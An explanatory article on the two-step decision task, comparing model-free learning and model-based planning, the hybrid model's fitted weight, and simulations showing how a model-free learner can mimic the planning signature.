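# Model-free strategies that look like planning in the two-step task

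## The two-step task and the two strategies it was built to separate

The two-step task is a repeated-choice experiment that psychologists and neuroscientists use to estimate how much a person or animal works out where its actions lead, and how much it repeats choices that were rewarded before. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with human volunteers. On every trial, the first choice usually leads to the place associated with it but sometimes to a different one, and either place may give a reward. A planner should react to a reward in the unexpected place differently from someone who repeats rewarded choices, and experimenters infer the strategy from that difference. Researchers have since given versions of the task to rats, mice, monkeys, neural networks and language models. The inference has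 proved less reliable than it seemed in 2011, because some learners that never look ahead still produce the pattern that researchers read as planning, and some planners with a mistaken picture of the task look partly as if they are repeating rewarded choices.

The two strategies get their names from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. A model-free learner estimates how good an action is from the rewards that followed it, without predicting where the action leads. A model-based planner evaluates an action at the moment of choice by predicting the states it leads to and weighing their values. The "model" is what the learner believes about where each action leads.

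### Outcome devaluation, the older test

Decades before 2011, psychologists could already test whether behaviour was planned or habitual. The test grew out of a dispute over what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever for food. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a bond between a situation and a response, and that the animal learns nothing about the food itself. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn a kind of map, which includes knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. As *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains, a rat that no longer wants the food should press less if Tolman was right and keep pressing if Thorndike was right.

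Outcome devaluation checks this in three phases. First, the rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then the experimenter spoils the pellets, typically by letting the rat eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, and the experimenter counts the presses without delivering any food. The food must be withheld because a rat that got a pellet and found it disgusting could learn to press less during the test, and the drop would not show what it knew beforehand. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual control group, which gets the same pellets and injections but on separate days, so that it never connects them. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers and two flavours, only one of which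 the experimenter spoils. This controls for a general loss of motivation, which would reduce pressing on both levers.

If pressing for the spoiled food drops, psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed; if it continues unchanged, they call it a habit. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about, and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Moderately trained rats are usually goal-directed by this test and heavily trained rats often are not, but the amount of practice is not the only factor. According to Bouton, about 360 pairings of press and pellet can create a habit when the rat may press at any time, yet rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 pairings.

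The devaluation test yields little data per subject. Each subject goes through one devaluation and one test, and the test has to be short because every unrewarded press teaches the animal something new. In one human version, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the whole test consisted of nine trials. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) raises two further problems. A subject that ignores devaluation may have a strong habit or a weak capacity for planning, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The test also measures only behaviour that the subject has already acquired, not how the subject learned it. Neuroscientists who record brain activity also had a more practical reason to want a different task. As Akam and colleagues explain, they wanted large sets of decisions in which the relevant quantities vary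 by degrees.

A task in which the value of the outcomes keeps changing addresses most of these complaints, because each trial acts as a small revaluation and the next choice tests its effect. Daw and colleagues described their design this way, as an extension of the one-shot devaluation challenge.

### The 2011 design

Each trial begins with a choice between two first-stage actions, A and B. Action A leads to second-stage state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, and these probabilities are reversed for action B. A transition is common if the action leads to its usual state and rare if it leads to the other. In the second-stage state, the participant chooses between two options specific to that state and wins either money or nothing.

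In the original task, the first-stage options were Tibetan characters in coloured boxes, chosen because they meant nothing to the participants, and the second-stage states differed in colour. A session had 201 trials, and participants had two seconds for each choice. Later versions often use a story instead, in which two rockets fly to two planets, each with two aliens who may give out treasure.

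The 70/30 transition probabilities stayed fixed throughout, while the four reward probabilities drifted independently. After every trial, each reward probability took a small random step (Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025), bouncing back whenever it reached 0.25 or 0.75. Over a hundred trials, such steps typically add up to about 0.25, half the permitted range, so the best option early on may be the worst later, and participants have to keep learning. Before the session, the experimenters told participants that the reward probabilities would change, that the transition probabilities would not, and that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the two states, but not which one. Participants then did 50 practice trials with different pictures.

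### Two ways to value the first choice

At the second stage the two strategies coincide. Nothing lies beyond that choice except the reward, so there is nothing further to plan. Both learners keep a value *q* for each second-stage option, an estimate of how often it pays, and correct it after each outcome *r* (1 for a reward, 0 for none):

q ← q + α·(r − q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that the learner corrects in each update.

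The difference lies in how A and B get their values. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write out the standard model-free algorithm, SARSA(λ). For a trial that began with A it comes down to:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α·[q − Q(A)] + α·λ·[r − q]

Here *q* is the value, before its own update, of the second-stage option that the learner chose. The first bracket moves A's value towards *q*. The second adds the reward prediction error, scaled by the eligibility parameter λ. With λ = 1 the two *q* terms cancel, leaving α·[r − Q(A)], so A's value moves towards the final reward alone. With λ = 0 the reward directly changes only the value of the second-stage option, and it affects A's value only when A next leads there and the learner picks that option again.

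This formula has no term for the 70% or 30% transition probabilities. The learner stores one number per action, a running summary of the outcomes that followed it. Drummond and Niv point out that nobody can later break this number down to correct only the component that has changed. A driver who relied on such values could not use news of a road closure until the closure had disrupted a few journeys.

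The planner keeps no stored value for A or B. At each choice it computes

Q(A) = Σ P(state | A)·V(state)

where P(state | A) is the probability of reaching a state after A, and V(state) is the higher of the two option values there, on the assumption that the planner will take the better option when it arrives. In this task that gives

Q(A) = 0.7·V(a) + 0.3·V(b)
Q(B) = 0.3·V(a) + 0.7·V(b)

Subtracting the equation for Q(B) from the one for Q(A) gives Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.4·[V(a) − V(b)]. The planner therefore favours whichever action usually leads to the better state, regardless of how it learned about that state.

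Neither learner always takes the action with the higher value. The usual assumption is a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(choose A) = exp(β·Q(A)) / [exp(β·Q(A)) + exp(β·Q(B))]

With β, the inverse temperature, at 0 the choice is a coin flip. As β grows, the better action wins more and more reliably.

### One trial, worked through

In this example, every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner chooses A, a rare transition takes it to *b*, and the option it picks there is rewarded.

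For the model-free learner with λ = 1, the value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5·(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. B stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to repeat A. A learner with λ = 0 would leave A at 0.5 for the moment, because the option in *b* was also worth 0.5 when the learner reached *b*.

The planner raises the value of the option that paid to 0.75, and V(b) rises with it, while V(a) remains 0.5. Its next comparison is

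Q(A) = 0.7·0.5 + 0.3·0.75 = 0.575
Q(B) = 0.3·0.5 + 0.7·0.75 = 0.675

and it tends to switch to B, the action it did not take, because B is the better way back to *b*. With β = 5 the model-free learner repeats A with probability 0.78 and the planner with probability 0.38. (These settings are realistic: Kool and colleagues use the same α and β to mirror the typical values fitted to the 2011 volunteers.)

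### Stay probabilities and the planning signature

The same arithmetic for the other three kinds of trial gives the full prediction. For simplicity, each second-stage state has a single value, as in versions of the task without a second choice. With two options per state, a failure would lower the state's value only if it followed a choice of the better option. The entries below are stay probabilities (the chance of repeating the previous first-stage choice) after one trial that starts from equal values, with α = 0.5 and β = 5.

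| Previous trial | Model-free learner (λ = 1) | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.62 |

In the model-free column, only the reward affects the next choice. In the planner's column, a reward favours staying after a common transition and switching after a rare one, and the absence of a reward has the opposite effect. For example, if the planner chooses A, lands in *b* and gets no reward, it has reason to choose A again, because A usually doesn't lead to *b*. This interaction between transition and outcome is the planning signature. Daw and colleagues found both a reward effect and the interaction in their volunteers, and interpreted the choices as a mixture of the two strategies.

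Two sums condense the four probabilities. In the form that van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, use, with C and R for common and rare and + and − for reward and no reward, they are:

Reward index = [P(stay | C+) + P(stay | R+)] − [P(stay | C−) + P(stay | R−)]
Planning index = [P(stay | C+) + P(stay | R−)] − [P(stay | C−) + P(stay | R+)]

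The reward index and the planning index each run from −2 to 2. A perfectly consistent planner would score 0 on the reward index and 2 on the planning index, while a perfectly consistent model-free learner with λ = 1 would score 2 and 0. The learners in the table are less consistent. The model-free learner scores about 1.1 on the reward index, the planner scores about 0.5 on the planning index, and each scores zero on the other index. Both have the same learning rate and β, and the planner's score is lower only because the 70/30 transitions shrink the gap between its two action values to 0.4 of the gap between the two states' values. So a reward index twice the size of the planning index does not mean twice as much model-free learning as planning.

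The sum of the two indices is twice the difference between P(stay | C+) and P(stay | C−), so it depends only on common trials. The reward index minus the planning index is twice the difference between P(stay | R+) and P(stay | R−). Both strategies favour the same choice after a common transition, so only the rare trials, about 60 in a session of 201, can distinguish them.

Most published analyses replace the sums with a logistic regression, which uses the same two facts about the previous trial to predict staying or switching. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, code reward as +1 or −1 and transition as +1 (common) or −1 (rare), and include both as predictors along with their product. The coefficient on reward corresponds to the reward index and the coefficient on the product to the planning index, while a constant absorbs any general tendency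 to repeat a choice. For the learners in the table, the two coefficients would be 1.25 and 0.5. However, the clean separation depends partly on the equal starting values, and Feher da Silva and Hare showed in simulations that it can fail when one state consistently gives more reward than the other.

Gillan and colleagues checked directly whether the planning signature picks out the same people as the older test. Ninety people recruited online played two interleaved two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless, though each choice still cost a cent. Over the next 20 trials, with outcomes hidden, a goal-directed player should have stopped responding in the worthless game. People who cut back more in that game had shown a stronger planning signature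 beforehand (p = 0.003), but the size of their reward effect was unrelated to how much they cut back (p = 0.95). In the regression, the estimated signature was more than twice the average for people one standard deviation above the mean in sensitivity to devaluation, and about zero for people one standard deviation below it.

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, had already compared the two kinds of test and also found more model-based choice in people who responded more strongly to devaluation. This is decent evidence that the tests measure something in common. But it is a correlation across people, and careful participants might do well on both tests for reasons that have little to do with planning. Gillan and colleagues tried to control for this by including the number of failed attempts at a comprehension quiz as a covariate.

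## The 2011 experiment and the fitted weight on planning

Daw and colleagues established the task in an experiment with 17 healthy adults, who lay in a brain scanner and made their choices with a button box. On average, each person missed the response deadline on about two of the 201 trials.

Across the group, the regression on the previous trial showed a clear effect of reward (p < 10⁻⁸) and a clear interaction of reward and transition (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵), which is the planning signature. The transition alone had no significant effect (p = 0.5), as both strategies predict. People also tended to repeat their last first-stage choice regardless of the reward or transition (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²), which neither strategy explains. At the individual level, the reward effect was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 participants, the interaction in 10, and both in only seven. Even these counts depend partly on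 the group's data, because a hierarchical regression pulls each person's estimate towards the average.

### The hybrid model

The regression looks back only one trial. To use the whole sequence of choices, Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model, a simulated learner that runs the model-free learner and the planner side by side and chooses by a weighted average of their values. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, write out its equations. Both components work as described earlier, except that there are now two learning rates: α₂ for the second-stage values, which the two strategies share, and α₁ for the model-free values of the first-stage actions. The model-based weight w mixes the planner's value of an action, Q_MB, with its model-free value, Q_MF:

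Q_net(A) = w·Q_MB(A) + (1 − w)·Q_MF(A)

Finally, a softmax rule turns the mixture into a choice. It includes a bonus ρ for the action chosen on the previous trial, where rep(A) is 1 if that action was A and 0 otherwise:

P(choose A) ∝ exp[β₁·Q_net(A) + ρ·rep(A)]

Second-stage choices follow a softmax on the *q* values with a separate inverse temperature, β₂. Participants had to learn which state each action usually led to, so the planner in the version that Gijsen and colleagues fitted counts the transitions so far and adopts the arrangement that best matches them. It settles on one arrangement within a few trials.

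That makes seven free parameters per person. The table gives the estimates for the 17 participants.

| Parameter | What it controls | Median | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Learning rate, first-stage model-free values | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| α₂ | Learning rate, second-stage values | 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| λ | Direct effect of the reward on the first-stage value | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.94 |
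| β₁ | Consistency of first-stage choices | 5.19 | 2.76 to 7.45 |
| β₂ | Consistency of second-stage choices | 3.69 | 2.69 to 5.16 |
| ρ | Tendency to repeat the last first-stage choice | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| w | Weight on the planner's values | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |

The earlier worked example, in which A leads by a rare transition to *b* and wins, shows the effect of a weight of 0.39. With α = 0.5, λ = 1, β = 5 and no repetition bonus, the model-free learner values A 0.25 above B, and the planner values it 0.10 below. The mixture values A above B by 0.61 × 0.25 − 0.39 × 0.10 = 0.11, so the combined learner repeats A with probability 0.64. After a rewarded common transition, that probability is 0.72. The learner is more likely to stay than to switch in both cases, but planning makes it less likely to stay after the rare transition. The two preferences would cancel only at a weight of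 about 0.71.

### How well it fitted

Daw and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each person by maximum likelihood. For any setting of the seven parameters, one can run the model through the rewards and transitions a participant experienced and calculate the probability it gave to the participant's choice on each trial. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score, and a search program looks for the setting with the highest score. The search allowed w and λ to go below 0 or above 1, so that a test of whether the median differed from those limits would be meaningful. The median w differed from both (p < 0.005).

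The fit was better than chance for all 17 participants. The median score corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.60 for each choice a participant made, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip.

To test whether all parts of the hybrid were necessary, the researchers compared it with four simpler models, each of which fixes w or λ at one of its limits. In the table, the loss of fit is the drop in log-likelihood summed over all participants. The exceedance probability is the probability that a model is the most common of the five in the population from which the participants came.

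| Model | Loss of fit against the hybrid | People for whom a likelihood-ratio test preferred the hybrid | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | – | – | 92% |
| Model-free only (w = 0) | 54 | 5 of 17 | 3% |
| Planner only (w = 1) | 137 | 14 of 17 | 0.2% |
| Hybrid with λ = 0 | 88 | 14 of 17 | 0.1% |
| Hybrid with λ = 1 | 28 | 4 of 17 | 5% |

For the group as a whole, the hybrid clearly outperformed the purely model-free learner (p < 5 × 10⁻¹⁵). For most individuals, the likelihood-ratio test did not justify adding a planner. It did so for only five, although a Bayesian comparison, which weighs fit against flexibility differently, favoured the hybrid for 11. Adding the planner also improved prediction only slightly, raising the typical probability of an observed choice from about 0.603 to 0.608. Half of those choices belong to the second stage, where the strategies agree, which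 limits the possible improvement, but the planner still adds only modestly to a model that already predicts most of what can be predicted.

Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, rises and falls with reward prediction errors, and neuroscientists had taken it as a sign of model-free learning. Daw and colleagues used brain scans to test this. From the fitted hybrid, they calculated each person's prediction errors under model-free values and how those errors would differ under the planner's values. The difference explained some of the striatal activity beyond what the model-free errors explained, which it should not have done if the signal were purely model-free. It explained more in people with a higher w (r² = 0.28, p = 0.027).

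A simpler analysis using only the previous trial's events gave weaker support. When people chose the same action on two trials in a row, striatal activity at the start of the second reflected whether the first had been rewarded (p < 0.005). Across the group, this effect of reward did not reliably interact with the transition (p > 0.4), although people with a larger interaction again had a higher w.

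The mixed signal was hard to explain under the two-system theory, because a planner recomputes its first-stage values at every choice and does not need a reward prediction error to correct them. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planner's values might help train the model-free system, which could later favor the same actions without any new planning.

### From the signature to planning

The argument from these results to planning has three steps:

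1. People's choices show the planning signature.
2. Among the strategies that people might be using, only planning produces it.
3. Therefore people plan, at least in part.

The experiment supports the first statement well, at least for the group, but it does not test the claim that only planning produces the signature. Every model in the comparison was the hybrid or a special case of it, and within that family only the planner's formula contains the transition probabilities. If the interaction in people's choices had come from something other than planning, fitting would still have raised w, because nothing else in the models could account for it. The hybrid would then still have outperformed the model-free learner in the comparison, as it did.

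The 92% figure is the probability that the hybrid is the most common of five models, and it would have to be recalculated if somebody added a sixth. It does not measure how likely the hybrid is to be true.

Restricting the list to these candidates was reasonable at the time, because devaluation experiments had already given independent evidence that animals both plan and form habits, and the researchers wanted to know how the two combine. But that evidence came from other experiments, so it can't be counted as a finding of the two-step task. The scans don't supply the missing evidence either, because the planner's prediction errors in that analysis came from the hybrid model itself, and any strategy whose values resemble the planner's would correlate with the same brain activity.

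Akam and colleagues later showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions, for instance when a habit depends on where the last trial ended as well as on the reward. The fit can also underestimate planning, since a planner who misunderstands the task may receive a w well below 1.

### What w can and cannot measure

Suppose for the moment that a person really does blend the two strategies. The softmax rule then makes the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to

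β₁·w·[Q_MB(A) − Q_MB(B)] + β₁·(1 − w)·[Q_MF(A) − Q_MF(B)]

plus or minus the repetition bonus. The strength of planning in this expression is β₁·w and the strength of model-free learning is β₁·(1 − w), so w is the planner's share of the total. Someone with β₁ = 4 and w = 0.5 has a planning strength of 2, and so does someone with β₁ = 10 and w = 0.2. The lower w of the second person reflects a much stronger attachment to rewarded actions and no weakness in planning. And when β₁ is close to zero, the choices are nearly random and hardly constrain w at all.

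The hybrid model blends the two values on every trial, with a weight w that stays constant throughout the session. The weight therefore describes how much planning influences each choice, rather than how often a person plans. Someone who planned on some trials and acted from habit on the rest would still get a single intermediate weight.

Changes in the other parameters can partly mimic a change in w. After one rewarded trial from equal starting values, the model-free push towards repeating A is proportional to β₁·(1 − w)·α₁·λ, and the push from planning is proportional to β₁·w·α₂. People with quite different parameter values can have the same two products. In the table, both learning rates are 0.5, every value starts at 0.5 and there is no repetition bonus.

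| w | β₁ | λ | Stay after common transition, reward | Stay after rare transition, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Only the longer history can separate these three learners. For example, the lower λ is, the more the first-stage value depends on rewards from the second-stage options on earlier trials. A session of 200 trials contains only some of this information, so the estimate of w depends on the fitting method. For the brain analysis, Daw and colleagues refitted the same choices, letting w vary between people but holding all other parameters common to everyone. The mean w was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with a median of 0.39 from the separate fits. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, and the rest comes from the change in fitting method, since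 the choices were the same.

This matters most when researchers treat w as a trait. A trait measure should be reliable, meaning that two measurements of the same person roughly agree, but the 2011 experiment measured each person only once. Correlations with other traits offer a little indirect evidence of reliability. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) fitted several extensions of the hybrid that kept w to two-step data from 548 people. In all of them, w fell with age (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and rose with IQ (0.12 to 0.19), so it cannot be pure noise. These correlations are still weak evidence of reliability. A measure's correlation with something else can be as high as the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of only 0.04 would allow a correlation of 0.2.

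Errors in the rest of the model also distort the estimate of w. If people do something that the hybrid leaves out, the effects will shift the estimates of the parameters it does have. Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, tested alternative versions of the model-free and model-based components on 29 people, in a task whose transitions were fully predictable. Their comparison favoured learners that attach value to a whole sequence of actions, which the 2011 equations do not allow. Later studies compare many more candidates than the original five. One list in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* has five model-free models and 12 with a model-based component, and several of these let unused values fade or let the tendency to repeat build up over many trials.

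### A measure for psychiatry

Daw and colleagues ended their paper by pointing to overeating, undersaving and drug abuse. Some researchers attribute drug abuse to habits that have escaped control. The task appealed to psychiatry because a short computer game seemed to give each patient a number for the balance between planning and habit. According to Gijsen and colleagues, research on conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling disorder has generally used the hybrid model.

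The best-supported finding is that people with more compulsive symptoms score lower on planning. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled five datasets with 4,990 people who had played versions of the task. To find the combination of symptoms that best predicts reduced planning, they generated 7,665 candidates by analysing every possible subset of nine questionnaires. A dimension that earlier work had called "Compulsivity and Intrusive Thought" ranked ninth, with almost the same effect as the top candidate, and predicted reduced planning better than the total score on any single questionnaire.

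Its effect was nevertheless tiny, with an f² of 0.014 in the comparison with the questionnaires. This corresponds to about 1.4% of the variation in planning scores that remained after allowing for age, gender and education or IQ. Researchers usually set the threshold for a small effect at an f² of 0.02. Such an effect may help researchers identify mechanisms in large samples, but they can infer almost nothing from it about an individual patient. The finding also depends on what the planning score measures. If part of the signature comes from something other than planning, compulsive people may differ in that other thing.

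### Later models of the same choices

Gijsen and colleagues tested active inference as a rival to the hybrid model. An active-inference agent keeps a probability distribution over how often each option is rewarded, whereas the hybrid keeps a single number. The agent plans to gain information as well as reward, so it becomes more likely to choose an option it hasn't tried for a while. This suits a task in which the reward probabilities keep drifting.

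Gijsen and colleagues fitted both models to four public datasets, of 197, 24, 21 and 36 people. Active inference fit two of them better, and the models scored about the same on the other two. The two datasets where it did better showed more signs of planning and deliberate exploration, and some of the advantage seems to come from learning with distributions. About half of all participants were sensitive to the information an option would yield, although the model did not fully reproduce how they explored. These results count against the hybrid as a complete description of human choice, but they don't weaken the case for planning, because the active-inference agent uses the transition probabilities just as the hybrid's planner does.

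In 2026, two groups used language models to search for better models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, first selected participants whose choices a small language model predicted better than the hybrid did. They summarised which groups of internal features were active in the language model during those predictions and gave the summaries to a second model. The second model proposed new mechanisms, which a third step turned into code. The resulting program lets the weight on planning change from trial to trial. It also adds lapses of attention, fatigue and rule-like preferences at the second stage.

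Sun and colleagues then compared the program with a standard hybrid on people whose data had not been used in the search. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of two points per parameter to the misfit. Lower scores are better. The program averaged 262.45 against the hybrid's 268.77 on one dataset, and 465.95 against 478.29 on another. A program that the same search produced without the internal summaries scored 268.73 and 473.53.

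Those margins are less secure than they look. Sun and colleagues refitted every parameter to each new person's complete set of choices, so the program never had to predict choices it had not been fitted to. They also did not test whether the difference was significant. The program has 24 parameters, while their hybrid has five. Without the penalties for parameters, the program fits better by about 44 points on the first dataset and 50 on the second. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common alternative to the AIC, adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the logarithm of the number of observations. At 250 trials per person, that is about 5.5 points, so the program's 19 additional parameters would add about 105 points on the first dataset and slightly more on the second, where people played 400 trials. The hybrid would therefore have the better BIC on both datasets.

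In a harder test, Kwon and colleagues compared the hybrid with programs developed from it by an automated search. Their system uses a language model to write and rewrite candidate programs, 200 in each run, and keeps those with the best BIC. The final comparison used the fifth of their 548 participants whose data had played no part in the search. They fitted the parameters to each person's first 100 trials and scored the predictions for the last 100. The hybrid scored 255.22, while the programs developed from it averaged 221.32 over five runs (lower is better).

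The comparison somewhat favors the new programs, because this hybrid was a reduced version with only three parameters. It had no λ and no repetition bonus, although the tendency to repeat was one of the clearest effects in the 2011 data. Good scores from automated search also need checking. When Kwon and colleagues switched off both the check for invalid programs and the routine that prunes redundant parameters, one set of runs reached an average of 158, and some of the code in such runs used the choice it was supposed to predict.

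Their most informative result came from a search that started with a purely model-free learner. Its programs averaged 221.16, about the same as those descended from the hybrid. The best of them has three parameters and no transition probabilities. It is an ordinary model-free learner whose stored values shrink a little after every trial. The best descendant of the hybrid keeps w, shrinks values in the same way and adds a bias that depends on whether the last trial went unrewarded.

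This tie means that a good overall fit for a model containing w is weak evidence of planning, since a model without a planner can fit the same people equally well. The tie does not show that people ignore the transitions, because the score also covers second-stage choices, and a program can predict most choices well while missing a modest interaction in the stay probabilities.

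## How a plain model-free learner can show the planning signature

Because overall fit is a weak guide, the case for planning rests mostly on the interaction in the stay probabilities. Whether that interaction indicates planning depends on the details of the task. Researchers soon began to change those details because planning in the original task earns almost no extra reward.

### Why planning did not pay

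Akam and colleagues simulated a planner and a model-free learner (λ = 1) on the original task, giving each the settings that earned it the most reward. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than a learner that chose at random at the first stage and learned only at the second. Choosing at random at both stages earns a reward on 50% of trials.

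The first choice has little effect on how much reward a participant wins. The reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75, and the better options in the two second-stage states differ by only about 0.13 on average. The 70/30 transitions reduce that difference to 40% of its size, so the two first-stage actions differ by about 0.05. Over 201 trials, even someone who knew every probability exactly would win only about five more rewards than someone who chose randomly at the first stage and perfectly at the second.

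Kool and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. They simulated the hybrid model with 11 values of w, from purely model-free to purely planning, and measured how much the reward rate rose with w. The slope was close to zero for every combination of learning rate and β that they tried. They traced this to five features of the task:

- The reward probabilities are too similar. Letting them range from 0 to 1 doubles the average difference between two options, from about 1/6 to 1/3.
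- They drift too slowly, so a model-free learner has time to catch up. With the wider range, planning paid best when the random steps were eight times larger than in the original.
- Rare transitions often take the planner to a state it did not want.
- The choice at the second stage makes the states more alike, because each state probably contains at least one decent option.
- A single win or loss says little about how good an option is. Points that equal the option's current value are more informative.

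Changing any one of these features made little difference. With all five changes, the relationship between w and reward became about 230 times stronger, but the ratio is this large partly because the original relationship was almost zero.

### Two tasks in which planning pays

Human volunteers plan in the original task anyway, perhaps because the experimenters have just explained the transitions to them. When a demanding strategy brings no more reward than a simple one, animals often settle into choosing the same option every time or alternating between the two. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version, the reduced task. Its common transition has a probability of 80% instead of 70%, and each second-stage state offers only one action. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

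In this task, a first-stage choice is correct if the action usually leads to the state currently more likely to give a reward. A correct choice is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and an incorrect one with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The difference of 0.36 is about seven times the typical difference in the original task. With the best settings for each, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4% (P < 10⁻⁶). These rates imply that the planner chose correctly about 91% of the time and the model-free learner about 76%.

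Kool and colleagues made all five of their changes at once. In their redesigned task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one spaceship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, whose payoff drifts between −4 and +5 points. The task has no rare transitions, so it uses the two starting pairs to distinguish the strategies. A planner that finds a good payoff on the red planet will tend to return there from either pair. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each spaceship, so the payoff changes only the value of the one it took.

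Kool and colleagues tested the redesign on people recruited online, who each played 125 trials of one version. Among the 197 people analyzed for the original design, the fitted w did not correlate significantly with the rewards they earned (r = 0.10, p = 0.15). Among the 184 who played the redesigned task, people with a higher w earned more (r = 0.55, p < 0.001). The median w was also higher in the redesigned task, at 0.48 against 0.27. People may have planned more because planning earned them more reward, but Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the predictable transitions or the chance of losing points could have prompted it instead. The values of w are also not strictly comparable between the tasks, since the model-free learner is at a different disadvantage in each.

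### An interaction without planning

The reduced task gives animals a reason to plan, but it also produces a false sign of planning. Akam and colleagues simulated the λ = 1 learner on it for ten sessions of 10,000 trials. Although this learner does not use transitions, its stay probabilities showed a clear interaction between transition and outcome (P < 10⁻¹⁰). The interaction also appeared over a wide range of learning rates and values of β.

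The update is identical after common and rare transitions, so the learner's values must already have differed, on average, before the trial began. This difference arises in two steps.

When a model-free learner chooses correctly, it usually already values the chosen action well above the other, so it is more likely to repeat that choice than an incorrect one, whatever happens next. Incorrect choices often occur when the learner has little evidence either way, or when the softmax rule happens to select the action with the lower value.

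After a correct choice, a common transition leads to the good state, which often gives a reward, and a rare transition leads to the bad state, which usually doesn't. Incorrect choices show the opposite pattern, so the combination of transition and outcome is a clue to whether the choice was correct.

Suppose a learner chooses correctly on 75 of 100 trials, close to the rate of the best model-free learner above. Each entry in the table is the number of choices multiplied by the probabilities of the transition and the outcome.

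| Previous trial | From 75 correct choices | From 25 incorrect choices | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48 | 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4 | 48/52 = 92% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 | 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 | 12/13 = 92% |
| Common transition, no reward | 75 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12 | 25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 | 12/28 = 43% |
| Rare transition, reward | 75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3 | 25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4 | 3/7 = 43% |

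A planner tends to repeat its choice after two kinds of trial, both of which occur mostly when that choice was correct. A model-free learner also tends to repeat correct choices, because it has learned that they are rewarded more often.

To turn these shares into stay probabilities, suppose every trial starts with a value of 0.61 for the correct action and 0.39 for the incorrect one. With β = 5, the softmax rule picks the correct action 75% of the time. The learning rate is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. After a correct choice and a reward, the value of the chosen action rises to 0.805 while the other stays at 0.39, and the learner repeats its choice with probability 0.89. After an incorrect choice and a reward, the value of the chosen action rises only to 0.695 while the other stays at 0.61, and the learner repeats its choice with probability 0.60.

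| Previous trial | Stay if the choice was correct | Stay if it was incorrect | Overall stay probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The transition makes no difference among correct choices or among incorrect choices. It matters only in the last column, which mixes the two in different proportions. The planning index is 0.28, although this learner has no model of the transitions and would score zero if every trial started from equal values.

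Akam and colleagues confirmed the explanation by examining the simulated learner's values at the start of each trial. The chosen action's value exceeded the other's by more on trials that then had a common transition and a reward, or a rare transition and no reward. They also found that the false interaction remained when the two states gave rewards with fixed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and when the probabilities drifted between 0 and 1. It disappeared when both states always gave rewards with probability 0.5, so that neither action was correct.

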